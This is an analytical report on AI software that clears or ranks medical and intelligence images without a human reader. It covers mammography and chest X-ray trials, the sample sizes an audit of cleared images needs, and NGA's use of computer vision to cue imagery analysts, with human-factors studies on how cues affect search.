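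The two strategies together found 252 cancers. Both found 174 of these, the AI strategy alone found 54, and ordinary double reading alone found 24. Eleven of those 24 were among the 19,917 examinations that the software had cleared. Radiologists had read the images for the other 13 with AI support.

*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), published by Transpara's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, compares 11 cancers missed with the software with 54 missed without it. The 54 should be compared with 24 instead, which still favours the AI strategy.

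Clearing images can't help anyone find a cancer, so the gain must come from the examinations that people still read. Double reading found 187 cancers in those examinations without AI and 228 with it, a gain of 41. Clearing missed 11 cancers that ordinary double reading would have found, which reduced the net gain to 30. A clinic that used AI support for the higher scores and ordinary double reading for the rest would have found 239 cancers, but it would have needed 39,834 more readings, or about 3,600 for each cancer missed through clearing. The overall rise in detection doesn't show this trade-off, which a screening programme short of radiologists might accept.

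Ten of the 11 cancers had been found by only one of the two radiologists reading without AI, according to ScreenPoint Medical, so they were probably subtle. Nine of the 11 were in tomosynthesis examinations, which made up less than half of the cleared group. A split this uneven would be unlikely by chance (P ≈ 0.03 by a simple test). Perhaps the software is worse at scoring tomosynthesis, or radiologists can see subtle cancers in the slices that neither they nor the software could see on an ordinary mammogram. Detection and recall with tomosynthesis were about the same under both strategies, and nearly all of the net gain came from ordinary mammography.

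The true number of cancers in the cleared group is probably higher than 11. The researchers knew about these 11 only because two radiologists had read the same images without AI. Any cancer that the software cleared and both radiologists missed is not counted. The trial also can't compare interval cancers between the two strategies, because every woman went through both, and a recall under one could prevent an interval cancer that the other would have allowed.

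### Chest X-rays without a radiologist

Software has been allowed to report normal chest X-rays alone in Europe since 2022, when Oxipit's ChestLink received a CE mark, the certification required for sale in the European Union. If ChestLink determines with high confidence that an X-ray shows nothing that needs action, it writes the report without a radiologist. The device register beudamed lists it as on the market in class IIb, the second-highest of the four EU risk classes. AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit* reports that the imaging company Sectra now owns it. ChestLink reports only normal X-rays partly because radiologists disagree about findings, according to Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?*

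Oxipit claimed a sensitivity of 99% and no clinically relevant errors in more than 500,000 X-rays at pilot sites, according to AuntMinnie's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI*. The company expects its ChestLink software to handle 15% to 40% of a clinic's daily chest X-rays. The share may be nearer the low end in hospitals, because many of their patients are ill. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload* (Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024), a Dutch study of several hospitals, found that software could identify half of the normal X-rays at an acceptable threshold. Only 29% of the X-rays were normal, so this would cut the workload by about 15%.

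Vasilev and colleagues are more optimistic in their review of 11 studies. They report that software cleared an average of 42.3% of X-rays and detected 97.8% of abnormal ones, and conclude that the software is ready for clinical use. The 42.3% average is unreliable because it gives a set of 810 X-rays the same weight as one of 1.3 million. It also includes the Dutch study's 53%, which seems to be the share of normal X-rays cleared, not the share of all X-rays.

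Vasilev and colleagues' own study in Moscow, one of the most favourable in their review, covers 575,549 screening X-rays, of which the software cleared 54.8%. The review reports a specificity of 100%, meaning no false alarms, which would require 45% of the people screened to have had an abnormality. The review puts the usual range at 1% to 20%, so the researchers may have counted as abnormal every X-ray that the software did not clear. Of the roughly 315,000 X-rays it cleared, 290 were abnormal, or about one in 1,100, which is a more useful figure than the specificity. Vasilev and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence across the review as low, because five of the 11 studies had a high risk of bias and the results varied widely.

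They also propose having two independent programs check each X-ray and clearing it only if both call it normal. They estimate that this would reduce the cost saving in Moscow only from 43.7% to 40.4%. They expect it to eliminate clinically significant errors, which is too hopeful, because two programs trained on similar images are likely to miss some of the same abnormalities, as readers and software do.

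### Approval for mammograms

In September 2026, Vara received what it describes as the first CE mark for software that reports screening mammograms as normal without a human reader. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* reports that the approval covers only organised screening, which excludes women with symptoms. It also reports that at least one radiologist must read every examination the software does not clear. No screening programme has to adopt the software, and some national guidelines forbid its use.

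Vara cites PRAIM as its main evidence. As The Next Web points out, PRAIM tested AI-supported double reading, so its evidence on clearing images by machine alone comes from a simulation. AITIC did test this kind of clearing, but with Transpara. ScreenPoint Medical states that neither Transpara's CE certificate nor its FDA clearance covers this use.

In the United States, neither the FDA's class for detection aids nor its class for triage software covers clearing images without a reader. In another field, however, the FDA has authorised software that works without a clinician. IDx-DR, authorised in 2018, examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (Imaging Technology News, June 2026) reported that Aidoc's First Read, which drafts preliminary chest X-ray reports, had received the designation, a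 step towards automated reporting. The designation can speed up the FDA's review, but it isn't permission to sell the product.

### Misses that leave no trace

If a radiologist misses a nodule, a second reader may catch it the same day, or someone may find it later by comparing the report with the image. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* describes such a comparison for 25,104 X-rays that radiologists had already reported. Software flagged 5,289 cases where the report and image appeared to disagree. An outside radiologist judged that 47 of these contained a relevant missed finding, and the hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35, or about one in 700 of all the X-rays.

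Running the software again on an image it cleared would not catch a mistake, because the image would get the same low score. The software's errors may also be more uniform than those of radiologists, who miss different tumours from one another. A program that gives low scores to one kind of tumour will do so at every clinic that uses it.

In mammography, cancers the machine misses appear later as interval cancers, or are found at the next screening if the tumour then scores above the threshold. Either can take two years or more, and a small number of misses would be hard to notice. At the rate in MASAI's control group, 20,000 women would have about 35 interval cancers, and chance alone could move that number up or down by about 12. Even if all 11 cancers cleared in the Córdoba trial had become interval cancers, the clinic might not have noticed the increase. Women with low scores probably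 have fewer interval cancers than average, which would make an increase somewhat easier to see.

### How many images an audit needs

The other way to find misses is for radiologists to read a random sample of cleared images. If the true miss rate is *r*, the chance that they find no missed targets in *n* images is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. If they find none, setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper confidence limit on *r*, which is very close to 3/*n*.

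| Cleared images read, with no misses found | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

An audit of 300 images is therefore almost useless for screening mammograms, since fewer than one in 100 would contain a cancer even if the software had cleared them at random. To show that the miss rate is below one in 10,000, radiologists would have to read about 30,000 cleared images and find no misses, which would take 250 hours at half a minute each. The main obstacle is collecting that many cleared images. The software in the Córdoba trial took 22 months to clear 19,917 examinations, so at that pace a clinic would have to read every cleared image for almost three years, and would save no work in the meantime. Screening programmes can pool their audits, but the combined result could hide a problem at one site.

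The calculation also assumes that the auditors see every target. In Córdoba, only one of the 11 cleared cancers was found by both radiologists, so one radiologist working alone would have found about six on average. If auditors detect 55% of such cancers, the audit needs about 55,000 images instead of 30,000.

A limit of one in 10,000 may be stricter than a clinic needs. In the Córdoba trial, there was about one known cancer per 1,800 cleared examinations (95% confidence interval roughly one in 3,600 to one in 1,000), yet the trial still found more cancers overall. A clinic should choose its limit before the audit by deciding how many missed cancers it would accept for the readings saved.

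### The images left for readers

After the machine clears some images, cancers are more common among those left for people to read. In the Córdoba trial, there were eight known cancers per 1,000 examinations in the whole group and 21 per 1,000 among those that people still read with AI. Radiologists recalled about 15% of the women whose examinations they read under the AI strategy, compared with 4.8% under ordinary double reading.

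As with MASAI's high-risk list, the higher prevalence may itself have helped radiologists find cancers, so the software's marks and scores may explain only part of the gain of 41. The higher prevalence may also have made radiologists more willing to recall healthy women.

The images left for radiologists are also harder on average. Verboom told Allegretto that radiologists made more mistakes on the examinations her group's software rated as uncertain, which are the ones they would be sent. A day without easy mammograms may be more tiring, and trainees would get less practice in recognising the normal variety of healthy breasts.

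The drop in the number of readings also overstates the time saved, as it did in MASAI. PRAIM's median reading times were 16 seconds for examinations tagged "normal" and 30 seconds for those with neither a tag nor an alert. At those speeds, clearing 63.6% of examinations would save only about 48% of reading time. This estimate is rough, partly because PRAIM and the Córdoba trial used different software.

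### New equipment, new populations and liability

A threshold that works on one hospital's images may not work on another's. SimonMed (2026), an American chain of imaging centres, tested an experimental program, developed on more than five million X-rays, that writes chest X-ray reports. It detected 62.6% of lung nodules in SimonMed's patients, and 80.8% after further training on the company's own examinations, with a modest loss of specificity. The same kind of difference could affect a rule-out threshold, although this program was not used to clear images.

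A change in the screened population can also change how often cleared images contain cancer, even if the software stays the same. If cancer becomes twice as common and the software still clears the same share of cancers and of all images, a cleared mammogram is twice as likely to contain cancer. This matters in Europe, where several screening programmes are extending the age range, because cancer rates vary with age.

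Oxipit begins each installation by running ChestLink on the hospital's old X-rays and reports to estimate how many X-rays it could clear. Vara sets a threshold for each site and monitors equipment changes, daily performance signals, and the cancer detection and recall rates. If any of these moves outside fixed limits, the site's radiologists go back to reading everything.

Monitoring of this kind should catch a sudden change in scores quickly. If a clinic normally clears 64% of examinations and a new machine raises this to 70%, the difference will be noticeable after about 1,000 examinations. Monitoring is much less likely to reveal a few missed cancers. In the Córdoba trial, clearing lowered the number of cancers found by about 5%, from 239 to 228, but chance alone could change a total of that size by 13% in either direction.

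Liability for a cancer in a cleared image is less clear, since no radiologist has judged the image. A patient might blame the manufacturer, the hospital, or the screening programme that accepted the threshold. According to Allegretto, Elías-Cabot and colleagues call for more research on the legal and safety questions. The wording of each product's approval would probably matter. ScreenPoint Medical tells users not to base decisions about patients solely on Transpara, so a hospital that let it clear mammograms on its own would be acting against those instructions. Vara's certificate allows this use, and the company's monitoring system also sets the threshold at each site, which could leave Vara with more of the responsibility.

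Vara says the same monitoring provides the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. This requirement does not apply to medical devices until August 2, 2028.

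## Cue order in satellite and drone image analysis

An intelligence agency that receives images from many satellites and drones already uses software to help decide which images an analyst opens. Unlike a screening clinic that lets software clear mammograms, the agency probably can't go back to having people read every image.

### What officials describe

Rear Admiral Michael Baker of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images for the armed forces and the rest of the government, described the order in which analysts and computers examine images at a conference in June 2026. MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency* reports his remarks. He said that an analyst first runs computer vision on an image, and that the computer is "already helping me to know which images to look at". The analyst then works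 out what the findings mean.

In medical terms, this is triage, perhaps followed by concurrent reading. Baker did not say whether the detections are already on the image when the analyst opens it, or how many images go unopened.

NGA's main detection system, Maven, directs analysts to "abnormal or significant activity" in near real time, according to the agency's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) reports that by May 2025 Maven had 20,000 active users and was available to every armed service and combatant command. Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, said that month that AI was also helping the agency sift millions of detections a day (MeriTalk, *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*, 2025). At five seconds each, a person would need about 1,400 hours to check a million detections, so presumably many never reach an analyst.

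Whitworth also said that analysts had sorted through 40% more imagery in a year with the help of computer vision, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says*. If the analysts' total hours stayed the same, they spent about 29% less time per image. But the 40% increase may include images that only the software searched, which would make it weak evidence of how fast people read.

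Some products reach users without any analyst's involvement. In June 2025, Whitworth said that NGA marks these with a standard template to show that no human hands have touched them, and that commanders and the President need to know this (Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*). The label reads "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), according to ExecutiveGov's *NGA Adopts Standardized Disclosure for AI-Generated Intel*.

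Vara's mammography software and ChestLink report without a human reader only on images they classify as normal. NGA's machine-made products presumably report findings, so a false detection could reach a commander unchecked. The label on these products warns the commander of that risk but can't warn of a miss, because an image in which the software finds nothing may never lead to a product.

AI is also common in the analysis NGA buys. In its Luno programme for unclassified commercial analysis, 85% to 90% of the contracts awarded by May 2026 used some form of AI, according to Defense Daily's *Vast Majority Of Luno Contracts Use Artificial Intelligence, NGA’s Commercial Chief Says*. This is a share of contracts, so it doesn't show how many images the contractors' staff looked at.

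Other statements are about plans. The AI blueprint Baker was presenting, meant to cover everything from collection to budgeting, had not yet come out. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* reports that Markham, another NGA official, said the agency is looking to automate some workflows so that analysts get information in minutes instead of hours.

### Finding a missile launcher with and without boxes

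*Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) reports an experiment close to satellite and drone image analysis. Twelve volunteers at an American air force base were asked to find a Scud missile launcher in radar images taken from a fighter aircraft. None had used radar operationally. Every image contained the launcher, a truck that resembled it and a communications van.

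Each volunteer saw 180 images without cues and the same 180 with four boxes marking where the detection software had responded most strongly. The boxes were visible from the start, as in concurrent reading, but volunteers could switch them off. The table gives the share of images in which volunteers found the launcher.

| | Open ground | Beside a line of trees | Among scattered trees | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
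| No boxes | 95% | 80% | 63% | 79% |
| Boxes, but none on a vehicle | 100% | 61% | 51% | 71% |
| Boxes on the launcher and truck | 95% | 91% | 53% | 80% |
| Boxes on all three vehicles | 86% | 96% | 82% | 88% |

Over all 180 images, volunteers missed 21% of the launchers and took about 5.5 seconds to find the others, with or without the boxes. They were more confident with the boxes, giving an average rating of 4.4 out of 6 compared with 4.1 without them.

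When none of the boxes was on a vehicle, volunteers had a miss rate of 29%, compared with 21% without boxes. See and colleagues conclude that such boxes are worse than none. That may be true, but the 21% covers all the images, and those in which the software marked no vehicle may have been harder for people too.

Two-thirds of the images had a box on the launcher, and one-third had no box on any vehicle. Because the totals were equal, any gain from the boxes in the first group must have come with a loss twice as large, in percentage points, in the second. If correct boxes raised detection by five points, misplaced ones lowered it by about ten. The other possibility is that the boxes had no effect on either group and the differences in the table come from the images.

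The number of false alarms also matters. In a 1986 study by Jauer and colleagues, reviewed by See and colleagues, operators correctly picked out 67% of radar targets unaided. They did no better with software that made three false alarms per image, but reached 90% with one false alarm and 93% with none. In a 1980 study by Fulkerson, the software always marked the true target, along with one, four or eight false alarms. Only the version with one false alarm was significantly better than no marks.

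These older studies offer little evidence that cues help people read an image faster. In a 1997 experiment by Entin and Entin, decisions took about 25% longer with an aid, perhaps because people stopped to look up the extra information it offered. If NGA's analysts now get through more imagery, much of the gain may come from leaving some images unopened, though current software is also far better than what these experiments used.

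### Targets that the software isn't looking for

A cue for one target can make people overlook another. In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) had 16 people, half of them military, search hilly terrain displayed around them for tanks, soldiers and land mines. For half the targets, an arrow showed which way to turn and became a sighting mark once the target was in view. Some scenes also contained a nuclear device, which participants were told to report before anything else. The cues helped them find the expected targets but drew their attention away from the device.

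Yeh (2000) reports in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* that people noticed more of the unexpected targets when the cues were only partly reliable. *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001) describes a task closer to drone work, in which 16 military personnel piloted an unmanned aircraft and searched for camouflaged targets with cues that were right either 100% or 75% of the time.

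An occasional wrong cue may keep people searching the image themselves. If so, software that rarely fails on the targets it was trained to detect could make analysts less likely to notice something new.

Deliberately poor cues would be a bad remedy, because people don't reliably stop using them. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, which cites work by Maltz and Shinar among others, people may keep depending on an aid that is right less than about 75% of the time, even when they would do better to ignore it. How much they depend on it can vary with how obvious its errors are. An analyst who checks a marked box and finds a rock learns at once that the software was wrong, but gets no such feedback when it misses a target, so analysts may learn to distrust false alarms without learning anything about misses.

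Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues studied reliance more directly in three experiments in which nearly 275 students did a visual detection task. They examined how an aid's perceived usefulness affects whether people use it, and compared reliance on machines with reliance on other people.

These experiments were designed to measure the effects of cues, their reliability and people's trust in them, not to find the best moment to show them. No published trial seems to compare cue orders among working imagery analysts, though agencies may have run classified ones. Eckstein and Irvine (2001), in *Evaluating the benefits of assisted target recognition*, argue that any test must separate the software's effect from other influences on an analyst's performance. They also write that such systems generally require a person to validate the software's results. A person who does only that is doing marks-only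 reading.

### What carries over from medicine

The effect of marks on visual search probably carries over from medical imaging to satellite and drone images, since people with no medical training also searched less of an image when marks were visible. Medical miss rates don't carry over, partly because a tumour can't change its appearance to avoid a detector, while the crew of a missile launcher can use forests, nets and decoys, and may learn what the software handles badly.

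Suppose software passes 95% of launchers to analysts in tests on old images. Crews then hide one launcher in five so well that the software passes only half of those. The share that analysts never see rises from 5% to 14%, but the test result on the old images stays the same. An analyst might have spotted the missed launchers despite the camouflage, but only by opening the images. The launcher experiment didn't test this, because no nets or trees hid its vehicles.

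Analysts also have an open-ended list of things to find. Mammography software is designed to detect signs of one disease, whereas an analyst may need to notice a type of vehicle or building that nobody has seen before. Developers can't measure a miss rate for a category they haven't defined.

See and colleagues knew where each launcher was because the Air Force had put it there for the test. In war, it can be hard or even impossible to establish what was on the ground, even for familiar targets and after an attack. They note that there was no evidence that anyone had destroyed a single mobile Iraqi Scud launcher in the Persian Gulf War.

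A missed cancer may surface later as an interval cancer. Similarly, a missed missile launcher can be exposed when it fires, because its crew can't hide the launch. But this exposes only the launchers that fire, and many other targets never do anything that reveals them. A launcher's crew can also move off within three to five minutes. The launch may not reveal where the launcher had been before, so nobody would know which earlier image, if any, had shown it.

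### Auditing unopened images

Analysts could check the software by searching a random sample of the images it ranked too low for anyone to open. If they searched 3,000 images and found no targets, the rule given earlier for cleared mammograms would put the upper limit at about one target per 1,000 images. A million unopened images could then still contain about 1,000 missed targets.

If the auditors found only 63% of targets, as the volunteers did with launchers among scattered trees, the audit would need about 4,800 images. This estimate is optimistic because the volunteers knew that every image contained a launcher.

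Image analysis has no biopsy or registry to reveal what an auditor missed, but two auditors could estimate the number of missed targets by searching the same images separately. Suppose one finds 12 targets and the other finds 10, with six in common, so that together they find 16. The standard estimate of the total is 12 × 10 / 6, or 20, which means both missed about four. The true total is likely to be higher, because camouflage that hides a target from one auditor will probably hide it from the other.

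An agency could also test the software with images whose contents it already knows, by photographing its own vehicles, hidden as an adversary might hide them, and mixing these images with the incoming ones. If the software passed all 300 such images to analysts, the upper limit on its miss rate for those targets would be 1%. This test takes far less work than a random sample because every planted image contains a target. But it gives no information about targets that nobody thought to plant, and a good result may not last once an adversary changes tactics.

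When an analyst finds a target at a site, such as a launcher, someone can also check the unopened images of that site from previous days, much as manufacturers of mammography software went back to old mammograms. This reveals real misses, but only of targets that somebody eventually found.

Audited images could also improve the software. Baker said NGA structures analysts' observations and feeds them back into its AI systems. If those observations come only from images the software helped select, the systems will rarely be corrected when they wrongly rank an image low. NGA could reduce this problem by having analysts open a random share of low-ranked images every day and feeding their observations back into the systems. Analysts should search these images without knowing their rank, because a low rank might lead them to stop early.
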